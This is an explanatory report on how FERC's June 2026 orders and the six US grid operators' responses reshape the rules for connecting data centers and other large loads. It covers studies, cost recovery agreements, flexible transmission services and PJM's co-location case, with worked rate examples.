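# How US grid operators responded to FERC's June 2026 orders on connecting data centers

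## How a data center gets connected to the grid, and who decides

A US data center that needs more power than local distribution wires can carry connects to the high-voltage transmission system, which moves electricity across a region. The utility that owns the lines, called the transmission owner, usually handles the connection. Across much of the country, a separate grid operator (formally a regional transmission organization or independent system operator) runs the transmission system and the wholesale power markets without owning the lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, regulates six grid operators: PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to Illinois; MISO, in the middle of the country; SPP, on the Great Plains; and the operators for California, New York and New England. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered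 all six to defend or change their rules for data centers and other very large users.

Engineers call anything that draws power a load. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial user at one site that has a peak demand of 50 megawatts (MW) or more, connects above 69 kilovolts, and does not share its connection with a power plant. Users of that size used to be rare, and utilities dealt with them one at a time. In 2025 PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30,000 MW of that growth, according to FERC's June order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

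### From application to power

Suppose a developer plans a 300 MW data center in PJM's territory. The developer first gives the local utility a site, a size, a voltage and a date. Loads above roughly 20 MW are usually too big for distribution wires, so the developer and the utility send a request to the transmission owner, which may be the same company as the utility. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a primer from a clean-energy research group, describes the three studies that follow, each more detailed than the last and often requiring more money from the developer.

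The feasibility study gives a rough price and timeline based on engineering judgment. The system impact study matters most because it determines what must be built and who is responsible for it. The transmission owner takes a computer model of the expected future grid, adds the 300 MW at the chosen substation, and simulates the hours most likely to cause trouble, such as summer and winter peaks and mild spring hours when demand is low. If a line overloads or the voltage violates a reliability standard, engineers design a fix. The facilities study turns those fixes into construction drawings, equipment specifications and a firmer price.

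In *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, a report for an association of power-system engineers, Thomas and Matevosyan (2026) found that only a minority of utilities had all of these steps. Most had designed their procedures for loads under 50 to 100 MW and rarely asked for the detailed models needed to study today's data centers. Without those models, a study that checks only for overloaded lines would miss how data centers react to faults. In July 2024, after an ordinary fault on the grid in northern Virginia, 60 data center facilities switched to backup power almost simultaneously. Demand on the grid fell by more than 1,500 MW and took hours to return completely. Developers also often deliver technical data late or change their plans, and the utility then has to repeat its study.

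PJM has a limited role in this process. The transmission owner includes the upgrades in the plan for its local network, takes comments on the plan, and sends it to PJM. PJM then runs what it calls a "do no harm" test, which checks only that the local projects will not hurt reliability elsewhere, and adds them to its regional plan. Other regions divide the work differently. In New York, the grid operator has its own system impact study for requests above 10 MW at 115 kilovolts or higher, according to National Grid's guide for applicants, *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*.

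Transmission service, the right to move power over the wires, also has to be bought, rarely by the data center's owner. Most large loads are retail customers of a utility or another supplier, according to *Speed to Power*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026). FERC calls that company the "eligible customer" and uses the term throughout its orders because the company deals with the grid operator. If it already buys network service from PJM, it notifies PJM of the new load and amends its service agreement. A company asking for new transmission service has to file a formal request, and PJM decides whether that request needs a study.

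After the studies, the developer signs a connection agreement and usually posts financial security, and then construction begins. Some of the equipment serves only the data center, including the short line to the substation, the breakers, and perhaps a new substation. The rest is network upgrades, which are new or stronger equipment on the shared grid. On a congested network, these upgrades can be far from the site. After testing, the utility switches on the power.

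In most places, the connection process doesn't determine whether the region has enough power plants to serve the new data center. Utilities address that in their long-term plans or, in regions such as PJM, through a market where companies buy commitments from power plants to be available. A developer can therefore have a finished connection in a region that is short of generation. Several of the disputes that followed the June orders concern this gap between connection and supply.

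### Why the generator queue is something else

The "interconnection queue" in news reports is often the line of power plants waiting to connect, which follows different rules from those for data centers. In 2003, after a growing number of disputes between generators and utilities, FERC imposed standard procedures and a standard contract for generators above 20 MW. In 2023 it replaced first-come, first-served processing with studies of groups of projects, required larger deposits and proof of readiness, and set penalties for late studies. In PJM, the grid operator runs the process, and PJM's *Generation Interconnection Fact Sheet* describes a contract among the developer, the transmission owner and PJM. Data centers and other loads have no such national procedure, and each transmission owner has its own.

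Generators have also had more choices than loads. A generator's owner can ask for a full connection and pay for the upgrades it requires, or accept a cheaper one that works only when the grid has room. The generator can also start up under temporary limits while construction continues, or use spare capacity at an existing connection. A load has typically received firm service, which Kahrl and Frick describe as a promise to meet its expected demand in all hours. The utility has to build whatever that promise requires before the data center can run at full power, even if the grid is short for only a few hours a year. Much of what the grid operators proposed in 2026 would give loads some of the choices generators already have.

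The two lines of requests are easy to confuse in Texas because their totals are similar. In March 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's reach, had requests for about 410,000 MW of new load and, separately, 458,000 MW of new generation and storage, by Thomas and Matevosyan's count. Its record peak demand was 85,500 MW. Many of the projects requesting load will never be built, since developers sometimes file several applications for one project.

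Still, the two processes overlap. A power plant next to a data center goes through the generator process even if all its output is for the data center. PJM also studies requests for new long-term firm transmission service in the same queue as generators. And Kahrl and Frick point out that where a region needs new plants before it can serve new loads, the generator queue may delay the data center.

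### Federal and state powers

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, and over practices that directly affect the rates for either. States keep authority over retail sales, including which companies may make them, and over local distribution, the siting of plants and lines, and the mix of generation.

A data center's connection falls on both sides of that line because a retail customer is connecting to interstate wires. FERC had historically not regulated load connections, as Energy Secretary Chris Wright acknowledged in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025). The leading Supreme Court case, *New York v. FERC* (2002), leaves open whether it can. The Court upheld FERC's authority over transmission that retail customers buy separately from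 their power. It also allowed FERC not to regulate transmission that a utility sells together with power at a single retail price, but did not decide whether FERC could.

Wright argued that connecting large loads to the transmission system falls "squarely within" FERC's jurisdiction. In June 2026 FERC made a narrower claim, that it has jurisdiction over the process for studying large loads. It reasoned that these studies determine which network upgrades the grid needs, and that the cost of those upgrades ends up in transmission rates. It said that it need not comprehensively address its authority over other aspects of adding large loads. The narrower claim looks safer in court because it stays close to rates that FERC already regulates, but it allows two utilities in the same region to keep treating the physical connection differently.

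### How transmission is paid for

PJM divides its territory into zones, each roughly the area of one transmission owner. A formula on file with FERC sets the yearly revenue that the owner may collect for its lines, and from that comes a rate per megawatt. The utility or supplier serving the data center then pays:

*network charge = the zone's rate × the customer's demand at the hour when the zone peaks*

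PJM bills suppliers for this monthly. A supplier pays little if its customers draw little power in the peak hour, even if they use a lot the rest of the year.

Whether a data center raises other customers' bills depends on how much its grid upgrades cost and whether the promised demand arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a zone has yearly transmission costs of $1 billion and a peak of 10,000 MW, which makes the rate $100,000 per megawatt. A data center then adds 300 MW to the peak. If its upgrades add $20 million a year, the rate falls to about $99,000 because more megawatts share the cost. If they add $50 million a year, the rate rises to about $102,000. If the utility builds those more expensive upgrades and the data center never opens, the rate rises to $105,000 and existing customers pay all of it.

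The developer normally pays in full for equipment that serves only its own site. Who pays for network upgrades depends on how they are planned. When a PJM utility plans them locally for a load it is adding to its existing service, the cost goes into the zone's rate. A customer that files a new transmission service request must pay for all the upgrades the request requires, as a generator does. If growth requires a larger regional project, PJM spreads the cost across zones. For the biggest lines, it allocates half the cost by share of peak demand and half by a model of who uses the line. Buckeye, a power supplier in Ohio, told FERC that about 10,000 MW of growth in the zone around northern Virginia, driven largely by data centers, had led to some $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

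State regulators decide, at the last step, how a utility divides its transmission bill among households, businesses and industry. Many have approved or are considering special retail terms for large loads, such as minimum payments. Several groups told FERC that these terms do not protect a neighboring cooperative or town utility, which pays the same zonal transmission rate but is not a customer of the utility that signed up the data center.

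### Sections 205 and 206

Most of the rules in dispute belong in a tariff, the FERC-approved document that sets a grid operator's rates, terms and procedures. The Federal Power Act provides two ways to change a tariff. Under section 205, the grid operator or a transmission owner proposes a change. FERC must accept the proposal if it is just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory, even if FERC would have preferred another design.

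Under section 206, FERC can replace an existing tariff, acting on a complaint or on its own initiative, but it must first find that the tariff is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC can open such a case with a show cause order, which requires the operator to defend its tariff or say how to fix it. FERC must also set a date from which refunds can run, no later than five months after it publishes notice of the case.

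For a grid operator, the practical difference is who writes the new rule. An operator facing a section 206 case can still file its own proposal under section 205 and keep control of the details. In June, FERC strongly encouraged the operators to do so.

### The road to June 2026

The Energy Department pushed for a federal rule. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed one to FERC under section 403 of the department's founding statute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025), said this power is seldom used. FERC must consider such a proposal and take final action on it, but does not have to adopt it. Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

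The proposal would have extended much of the generator system to loads. It covered new loads above 20 MW that connect directly to transmission lines, and would have set standard deposits, readiness requirements and withdrawal penalties for them. Where practicable, the same study would cover both loads and generators. Loads would pay for all network upgrades the studies assigned to them, though the department asked whether they should get some of the money back as credits. Data centers that agreed to cut demand when told to would get faster studies, and the department asked whether 60 days was feasible for those studies.

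Its legal case relied on the generator precedent, arguing that connecting a load is a critical part of transmission service, just as connecting a power plant is. It added that load connections directly affect wholesale rates, that the plan left retail sales and the siting of power plants to the states, and that any other reading would defeat the purposes of the Federal Power Act. The last two points answer objections more than they establish authority.

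More than 3,500 pages of comments followed. Many data center companies and power producers wanted clear and consistent rules in the tariffs. Vistra, a power producer, complained that PJM's tariff did not describe how PJM and the transmission owners decide which network upgrades a load needs. Public power utilities and cooperatives worried about paying for lines built for data centers that never arrive.

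FERC missed Wright's deadline. In its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), dated April 16, it promised "quick, efficient, and legally durable" action by the end of June and repeated that utilities could file their own proposals in the meantime. The order adopted no new rules, as the law firm Holland & Knight noted in *FERC To Act On Large-Load Interconnection Docket In June* (2026). PJM filed nothing on large loads in general before June.

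Many experts expected FERC to propose a national rule next, according to the American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* (2026). FERC instead issued the six show cause orders, which avoided a long rulemaking and a nationwide dispute over who controls load connections. But the orders do not cover the utilities of the Southeast and much of the West, which belong to none of the six grid operators.

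## What FERC ordered in June 2026 and what happened next

All five FERC commissioners backed the six orders, and each attached a separate statement. None of the orders changed a tariff. In its order to PJM, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff falls short of the legal standard because it has no clear rules for serving large loads. FERC gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the tariff or say what would fix it.

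In most of its demands, FERC asked PJM either to explain why its tariff was acceptable without a particular provision, such as a study deadline, or to propose one. PJM could choose its own design, but it knew fairly precisely what FERC wanted.

FERC's staff slides, *RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders*, list five areas that the orders cover, but the PJM order has only four headings: transmission service for large loads, cost shifting, services for flexible loads, and power plants that serve loads close by. The fifth area is co-location, where a data center connects on the power plant's side of the point at which the plant meets the grid. FERC had been handling co-location in a separate PJM case since February 2025, so it left the subject out of the June order to PJM and included it in the other five orders. The PJM order's heading on power plants does, however, also cover plants that serve co-located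 loads of 50 MW or more.

### A definition and an application process

PJM's tariff has no separate category for large loads. FERC wanted one to establish which loads the special rules would cover, and offered its 50 MW definition as a reasonable choice. Commenters had proposed thresholds between 20 and 100 MW, and FERC left PJM free to pick numbers that suit its own grid. The suggested definition counts all the load at a single site, even if the site has several grid connections, so a developer couldn't get under the threshold by splitting one campus between two substations.

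A utility or supplier acting for a data center should be able to apply at any time, whereas PJM accepts generator applications and requests for new long-term firm service in cycles. The applicant would pay PJM a nonrefundable fee, then pass readiness tests that get harder at each phase of the study by reaching project milestones, committing money, or both. It would also provide technical data on the load and disclose any substantially similar requests pending for the same data center company. ERCOT had proposed a similar disclosure rule for Texas in March.

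FERC is trying to deter speculative requests. Commissioner David Rosner wrote that current rules encourage developers to "shop around" a project among utilities for the fastest and cheapest connection. Engineers then study projects that nobody will build, and the duplicates inflate demand forecasts, which raises prices for everyone. A flat fee does little to deter a company that is about to spend billions on a campus, which is presumably why FERC wanted the commitments to rise as the study goes on.

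### A study in 60 to 90 days

In the order, FERC said it appeared reasonable for the whole study to take no more than 60 to 90 calendar days from the request. The customer would then get a report listing the equipment for its own site and the network upgrades, with a non-binding estimate of their cost and construction time.

FERC took the range from the comments. Several companies supported 60 days, and others either supported 90 or pointed out that SPP already had a 90-day process. The order does not analyze whether PJM's more than 40 transmission owners, many of which belong to the same few parent companies, could work that fast. FERC said it did not want to change who does which study, so a deadline in PJM's tariff would have to bind utilities that now run their own procedures.

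The order also adds work to the study it is meant to shorten. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff may not require tests of how the grid would withstand the sudden swings in demand that engineers have observed at large loads. It suggested electromagnetic transient studies, which simulate what power electronics do in fractions of a second and need detailed models of the equipment. Engineers would also have to account for a data center's willingness to cut its demand, since that could remove the need for some upgrades. A 60-day deadline looks hard to meet if the developer sends its technical data late, as often happens.

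A utility that met the 90-day deadline would have finished only a study. Construction comes afterward and can take years, so the study's timing gives little indication of when a data center will get power. In its November response, PJM proposed a much longer but broader study, a single one-year review of large loads and generators together (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

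FERC's demand about alternatives to new lines reflects its interest in construction time. The alternatives include sensors and software that set a line's limit according to the actual weather (dynamic line ratings), wires that carry more current on existing towers, and devices that push power from a crowded line onto an emptier one. Industry groups that promote this equipment told FERC that the equipment can add capacity within one to three years, which is closer to the time a data center takes to build. Chang cited a congested substation in San Jose, where such devices let the utility deliver another 100 MW of firm power over existing lines.

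FERC asked why PJM's tariff should not require engineers to consider these options in every study, whether or not the customer asks. Engineers who chose a conventional upgrade would have to show in the study report that the alternatives were not feasible, or would not be cheaper or faster. FERC did not require anyone to use the alternatives. Commissioner Lindsay See supported FERC's policy of spreading most network upgrade costs across all transmission customers, but said it works for ratepayers only if utilities keep looking for cheaper solutions.

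### Duties once the power is on

Several requirements would apply after the data center connects. The transmission customer, usually the utility, would send PJM hourly forecasts and live measurements (telemetry). The transmission owner would install faster instruments at the customer's expense, because a data center's demand can change too quickly for conventional equipment to record. Ramp limits would cap how fast demand may rise or fall. SPP's rules, which FERC had approved in January, set that cap at 20 MW per minute, so a 300 MW data center would need at least 15 minutes to go from zero to full power.

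Ride-through rules would require the data center to stay connected during brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. In July 2024, the 60 facilities in northern Virginia disconnected during such a disturbance and switched to backup power. As a last resort, PJM would be able to disconnect a large load remotely under conditions written into the tariff, such as an emergency. FERC left the figures for all of these provisions to PJM.

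All of these duties would fall on the company that buys transmission service. FERC wanted them in a standard service agreement between that company and PJM, because PJM might otherwise be unable to enforce them. The utility would then need matching terms in its own contract with the data center. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, may provide a more direct way to impose duties on data centers. Rosner noted that the organization was drafting registration criteria and accompanying standards for large computing loads, and that it hoped to finish the first phase in 2026.

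### Public costs and guaranteed payments

PJM's website lists transmission projects with their cost and main purpose, such as load growth, but state regulators can't tell from the list which projects serve data centers. FERC asked for one searchable place showing how much large load has applied to connect in each zone, which upgrades each request requires, and the expected cost of those upgrades. In February, the chair of Iowa's utility commission had told a joint meeting of federal and state regulators that states cannot assign a cost to whoever caused it unless they can see what caused it. Ohio's consumer advocate had gone further, arguing that the public has a right to know who is asking for the connections.

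The proposed database would cover only upgrades that utilities plan locally. FERC reasoned that regional projects already go through a more demanding public process. But regional projects are where data centers in one zone raise bills in another, and the database wouldn't separate out those costs.

The stronger protection is the cost recovery agreement, a contract among PJM, the transmission owner and the company buying transmission service for the data center. If the data center uses less power than planned, or never opens, that company would still make a minimum payment toward the transmission owner's yearly costs of providing transmission. It would also post security, such as a letter of credit, to back that payment.

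The same imaginary zone can illustrate what the agreement does. It has yearly costs of $1 billion, a peak of 10,000 MW and a rate of $100,000 per megawatt. A data center's utility asks for 500 MW, and the owner builds upgrades that add $50 million a year. If the data center takes all 500 MW, the rate stays at $100,000 per megawatt, because the owner spreads $1.05 billion over 10,500 MW. In this example, however, the data center takes only 200 MW.

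| Outcome | Rate per MW | Data center's utility pays for it | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 500 MW as planned | $100,000 | $50 million | $1,000 million |
| Takes 200 MW, no agreement | about $102,900 | $20.6 million | $1,029.4 million |
| Takes 200 MW, with agreement | $100,000 | $50 million | $1,000 million |

Without an agreement, other customers pay an extra $29.4 million every year for lines they didn't need. With an agreement, the utility pays $20 million in ordinary charges for 200 MW and another $30 million for the 300 MW it requested but did not use. The owner subtracts that $30 million from its $1.05 billion before setting the rate, which returns the rate to $100,000. If the owner kept the payment and still charged everyone the higher rate, it would collect the same money twice. FERC therefore asked owners to credit such payments in their rates and suggested that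 they show the calculation each year.

The example balances because the upgrades cost exactly what 500 MW of service would bring in. If they added $80 million a year instead, the rate would rise to about $102,900 even when the data center took all the service it asked for, and other customers would pay $28.6 million more. An agreement based on megawatts wouldn't help, since it only holds the utility to what it would have paid with the data center at full size.

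Chang warned in June, as she had about earlier agreements of the same kind, that payments "untethered" from the actual cost of serving a particular data center may not protect other customers. FERC's preliminary view was that the minimum should depend on the megawatts requested, but it said other methods might be reasonable and asked for proposals. It did not set a minimum percentage or an amount of security.

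Some utilities have already voluntarily signed such contracts directly with data center companies. AES Ohio, for instance, promised in a contract with Amazon to count Amazon's payments toward its transmission costs. FERC asked whether a contract like that could replace the new agreement if it protects other customers at least as well. FERC also made one non-preliminary finding, that a utility and a data center should file their contract with FERC when the data center guarantees payments toward the utility's FERC-regulated transmission costs.

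State rules don't make the federal agreement redundant, because minimum payments under a state's retail terms don't help neighboring utilities unless the money reduces the shared rate. The Kansas utility commission, which has approved such payments, told FERC that they also cannot protect customers when a region builds large transmission lines for data centers that never arrive.

### Flexible loads and nearby power plants

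A data center that can cut its demand needs less from the grid, but PJM had no network service that reflected this for an ordinary large load. FERC asked PJM to consider offering these loads three services that FERC had first required for co-located loads. Interim service would supply power when the grid has room, until the utility finishes the upgrades needed for full service. Firm contract demand would guarantee power up to a fixed number of megawatts. A 300 MW data center with its own batteries and generators might reserve 100 MW this way, and the utility would plan the grid for that amount. Non-firm contract demand would set a similar limit without the guarantee. For all three, the customer would need equipment that reliably holds its demand to the approved level.

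Rosner expected these options to speed up connections and lower bills. Chang supported exploring them but was more wary, calling them a fundamental change from the services FERC has used for three decades. The options mean running the grid closer to its limits and relying more on batteries, backup generators and control systems when it is most stressed. Chang asked each region whether the services might create unforeseen problems there. FERC asked how planners should treat a data center that may or may not choose a limited service, because a wrong guess would lead them to build too much or too little.

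The last heading concerns new power plants close to a data center. FERC suggested defining the two as electrically proximate if their combined effect on the wider grid is the same as if they shared a substation, for example when they are no more than two substations apart. If the plant produces only what the data center uses in each hour, very little extra power flows anywhere else. Engineers then need to study only the local wires, which is quicker and may avoid distant upgrades.

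PJM's normal generator studies don't take that into account. Eolian, an energy developer, told FERC that it had canceled a project in PJM because the study ignored load that could reasonably be expected nearby, and so assigned the project overly expensive upgrades. Trade groups for data centers also favored studying generators and load together.

FERC offered three ways to connect a new plant to serve a data center. The plant could get a temporary connection if its output followed the hourly forecast of the data center's demand. A new plant and a new data center could share an existing plant's connection, with controls that keep the power sent to the grid within the existing limit. Or the two could share a new connection and send no power to the grid. The first option would last only until the plant got an ordinary connection. FERC cited an existing SPP process as a model but did not require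 PJM to copy it. It also left open whether such plants could sell into PJM's markets.

The requirements under the four headings do not oblige anyone to build a power plant. FERC addressed the shortage of generation separately, by ordering PJM to report within 30 days on its plans for ensuring enough supply for new large loads. The report had to describe the proposals under discussion and give dates for votes and filings. FERC wrote that it remained concerned that PJM's efforts might fall short, but the June order required only the report.

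### How far FERC's authority stretched

FERC tied each demand to something it already regulates. It claimed authority over load studies because they lead to upgrades, and over cost recovery agreements because upgrade costs feed directly into transmission rates. For power plants near data centers, it relied on its long-standing authority over how generators connect to the grid, which it said still applies when a plant is meant to serve a data center next door.

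The operating duties are probably the most open to legal challenge, because disconnecting a data center remotely cuts off a retail customer, and states regulate retail service. FERC put the duty on the utility that buys transmission, which kept it within a contract for a service FERC regulates. FERC also said in the order that it does not intend to intrude on state authority over retail service. Chang hoped this restraint would reassure state regulators who had objected to the Energy Department's broader claim.

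Commissioner David LaCerte warned PJM that FERC would write the solution itself if PJM's proposals were inadequate, saying, "I am prepared to play jurisdictional hardball, if needed." He also conceded that the federal government generally does not come up with the best solutions. His warning has some legal force, but FERC would first have to make its preliminary findings final and then show that its own rules were just and reasonable.

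### Why six orders instead of one rule

One of Chairman Laura Swett's two reasons for proceeding region by region was that the regions already differed. PJM and SPP had changed some of their rules since Energy Secretary Chris Wright's proposal in October 2025, other regions were working on theirs, and grid operators and transmission owners divide their work differently from place to place. A national rule would have had to accommodate these differences.

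Her other reason was speed. A national rule requires a proposal, a final version, a round of objections, and filings from every utility showing how it will comply. FERC's 2023 overhaul of the generator queue began with a notice in July 2021, and compliance was still unfinished in June 2026. A rule opening power markets to groups of small resources, such as home batteries, went through the same steps from November 2016 until about May 2026.

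Those examples are slow ones, but individual cases can also take a long time. FERC opened the PJM co-location case in February 2025 and found the tariff unlawful that December. In June 2026 it was still rejecting parts of PJM's compliance filing and ordering another. Sixteen months is much shorter than five years, but the case suggests that the June orders could also take more than one round of filings.

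Chang described one drawback of the choice. Because each order opens a formal case, ex parte rules restrict private discussion of the issues between commissioners and the parties, including state regulators who might otherwise explain informally how things work in their region. FERC therefore depends on what people file. Another drawback is that developers building in several regions will have to learn several sets of rules.

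According to FERC's slides, the six regions are home to about 200 million people in more than 30 states and the District of Columbia, and account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand served at FERC-regulated rates. FERC encouraged utilities elsewhere to file their own proposals but did not require them to. It kept Wright's rulemaking docket open, and Swett wrote that a national rule remained possible.

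### The pause and the November filings

The orders set deadlines of July 20 for the reports on generation, August 3 for requests for a pause, and August 17 for full responses. FERC said it would not grant pauses "reflexively." An operator requesting one had to describe the proposal it was preparing and say when it would file, and no pause could exceed 90 days.

On July 28, PJM asked for the full 90 days, as did a group of its transmission owners. Silver Run, a smaller transmission company, made the same request on August 3. PJM said it needed to fit the new rules together with those from the co-location case. It planned meetings with its members from July to September and an advisory vote on October 28.

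The requests also show how PJM and the owners would divide the work. PJM would write the application and study rules. The owners, who have the exclusive right to propose changes to regional transmission rates, would draft the cost recovery agreements and propose the prices for the new services and any fines for customers who exceed their limits. FERC would therefore need more than one filing to judge PJM's answer.

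PJM's industrial customers, the power producer Constellation and the Corporate Energy Buyers Association supported the delay. On August 14, FERC (2026) granted it and moved the deadline for responses to November 16, with answers from other parties due on December 16. A company that filed its own section 205 proposal by November 16 would not have to respond to the June order for the time being. The section 206 case would stay on hold until FERC said otherwise.

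Some parties had asked FERC to clarify or reconsider parts of the June order. PJM mentioned those requests in its July motion and promised to account for them in its plans on cost shifting and transparency. FERC did not rule on the requests when it granted the pause.

All six operators chose to propose new rules. *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, gives the most complete count. New England's operator filed on November 13, and PJM, MISO and the operators for California and New York filed on November 16. SPP had until November 20 and filed a package in three parts on November 18 and 19. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) lists only five as of November 19. The missing operator was almost certainly SPP, which was just finishing its package.

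Because the operators filed under section 205, different deadlines now apply. The December 16 deadline matters only where a company responded directly to the June order. Protests against a section 205 filing are normally due 21 days after it is made, which is December 7 for the November 16 filings, although FERC can set another date. If FERC does not act within 60 days of the filing date, the proposal takes effect without its approval. For the November 16 filings, the 60 days end on January 15, 2027, or later if the operator asked for a later start. FERC can also restart the 60 days by telling an operator that its filing is incomplete.

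FERC can approve a proposal and still keep a June case open for any preliminary findings the proposal leaves unresolved. In August, it encouraged PJM and the owners to explain which findings their proposals resolve and whether FERC should close the case in full or in part. FERC also asked for start dates that leave time to carry out the changes and do not disrupt existing deals. A data center whose contracts are nearly complete may therefore connect under the old rules even after FERC approves new ones.

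## PJM's rules for data centers built beside power plants

FERC based much of the design of its June orders on its earlier PJM case on co-location. A co-located data center gets most of its electricity from the plant next door but usually relies on the grid when that plant breaks down or closes for maintenance.

PJM's tariff did not specify which transmission service, if any, a data center built beside a power plant had to buy. On February 20, 2025, FERC opened a section 206 case on this gap and merged it with a complaint against PJM by the power producer Constellation. FERC asked PJM and its transmission owners 38 questions. PJM replied that its tariff was lawful but suggested some improvements, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter. PJM also withdrew its guidance document on co-location until FERC ruled.

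FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable on December 18, 2025, partly because transmission owners had been treating similar data center projects differently. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), its June 18 ruling in the case, restates two further reasons. A data center beside a plant could benefit from regulation (the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand equal) and black start (plants that can restart the grid after a blackout) without helping to pay for either. PJM also had no service for a data center willing to limit what it drew from the grid.

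FERC considered ordinary network service, charged on the data center's full demand, a lawful option but not the only one. It told PJM to add interim service, firm contract demand and non-firm contract demand, and settled their terms through written briefs. It later suggested the same three services for flexible loads elsewhere. FERC made no findings on PJM's capacity market or on whether the region had enough power plants. Commissioner Judy Chang, who agreed with the result, called the decision a first step toward the planning reforms that ratepayers need.

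### A 1,000 MW plant with a 900 MW neighbor

Suppose a developer builds a 1,000 MW plant that will send 900 MW to the data center next door and 100 MW to the grid. *FERC Directs Revisions To Enable Co-Located Load (Data Centers) And Generation* (Grabow, 2025) explains that PJM needs to study only the 100 MW. The other 900 MW never reaches the shared lines, so the developer should not have to pay for upgrades to carry it.

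A developer gets the smaller study by asking for a connection below the plant's full output. FERC also told PJM to clarify how these plants could use a temporary connection, spare room at an existing plant's connection, or a faster process for projects that need no network upgrades or further studies. On April 16, 2026, FERC accepted PJM's procedures for new plants but not its changes to the definition of co-located load, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). In June, FERC rejected another PJM attempt at the definition, which would have drawn the line where ownership of the equipment changes.

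The process is harder if the 1,000 MW plant already exists and sells its power to the region. PJM must then run "necessary studies" of how the change would affect the grid, in which engineers check for overloaded lines, dangerous fault currents and instability in different seasons. The plant's owner pays for any upgrades and cannot start serving the data center until they are in place. If the data center is not buying network service, the owner must also give up the plant's capacity rights for the portion that serves it, according to PJM lawyer Stanisz (2026), in *Overview of June 18 Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders*. In this example, the plant might no longer be able to offer 900 MW to the rest of the region as dependable supply.

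PJM also wanted these owners to sign new connection agreements and to double their study deposit to $50,000. FERC ruled that owners could amend their existing agreements instead, and rejected the larger deposit because PJM had not explained it. But FERC accepted PJM's requirement that any plant owner serving a data center name the utility or supplier that will buy the data center's transmission service. An owner who does not want to do that can disconnect the plant from PJM and run it and the data center as an island.

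These terms make a new plant more attractive than an existing one. Rosner said the policy's "major emphasis" was on large customers building and paying for new generation, according to Mondaq's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order on Data Center Co-Location in PJM Region*.

### Interim service while the utility builds

The 100 MW study covers only power leaving the site. The data center would need transmission service to draw 900 MW from the grid if the plant fails.

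A customer with interim service can draw only as much power as PJM decides the grid can reliably deliver before the upgrades are finished. FERC agreed with PJM that customers have an "option to seek" this service, not a right to it, and gave PJM more discretion over how to study the requests. When the upgrades are finished, the customer moves to network service automatically.

PJM can interrupt interim customers before customers with firm service, and before it calls on businesses it pays to reduce demand ahead of an emergency. It can also interrupt them when the region is short of generation or reserves. FERC considered this fair because interim customers do not pay for generating capacity, as Stanisz noted. They pay the normal network rate for transmission even though PJM can interrupt them, so the data center's owner is paying mostly for an earlier start.

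### Firm contract demand

PJM does not have to supply more megawatts than the data center's utility has reserved, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*. Up to that limit, the service is about as secure as network service, and PJM cuts it only when it would also cut service to ordinary firm customers. The utility pays for generating capacity on the reserved amount, plus a transmission rate based on the zone's network rate.

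PJM had proposed a much more rigid rule that would have required a data center to reserve enough service for its entire demand, with firm service for whatever the neighboring plant did not supply and non-firm service for the rest. The 900 MW data center would have reserved 900 MW of non-firm service, usable only when the plant was out. FERC rejected the proposal because it made no allowance for data centers willing to shut down part of their equipment. Under FERC's version, the same data center could reserve just 200 MW of service, all of it firm, and cut its demand by 700 MW if the plant failed.

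A customer that reserves firm service cannot switch to non-firm service for five years and must give 42 months' notice to end the service. Without these limits, customers could drop firm service whenever they expected capacity prices to rise, after PJM had already bought capacity for them. PJM asked for an exception to let customers shift some megawatts from firm to non-firm service, but FERC refused because the exception would defeat the purpose of the rule.

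Requests for firm contract demand also go through the queue. PJM must study them in groups, through the same process it uses for new network service. The smaller reservation may reduce what the utility has to build, but it does not by itself shorten the study.

### Non-firm contract demand

A customer can reserve any amount of non-firm contract demand, including 0 MW. PJM can interrupt non-firm service before any firm service, much as it can with interim service. FERC found that PJM had not adequately explained which non-firm customers it would cut first, so a developer could not yet estimate how often PJM would interrupt its service.

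Customers pay no charge for generating capacity, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. The transmission owners wanted permission to charge as much for non-firm transmission as for firm. FERC refused because non-firm service should generally cost less, and told them to propose a lower maximum charge or discounts open to everyone. It also told PJM to write more detailed study procedures, modeled on those for its existing non-firm service, and to set a minimum term.

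A data center that reserves 0 MW still depends on the grid to keep its plant's generators synchronized with the others on the grid. FERC considered an extra charge for this but found that the briefs did not justify one, and invited companies to file proposals or complaints if problems appeared later. The data center's utility would still pay for regulation and black start. Those charges generally depend on the data center's full demand, so for the 900 MW data center they would be based on 900 MW, however much it reserves.

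The table below applies these rules to the 900 MW data center in the imaginary zone where transmission costs $100,000 per megawatt a year. It assumes firm contract demand costs the same per megawatt as network service, and it leaves out regulation, black start and smaller charges.

| Service | Yearly transmission charge | Capacity it pays for | Grid power if the plant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | $90 million | 900 MW | 900 MW |
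| Interim service | $90 million | None | Up to 900 MW, if the grid has room |
| Firm contract demand, 200 MW | $20 million | 200 MW | 200 MW |
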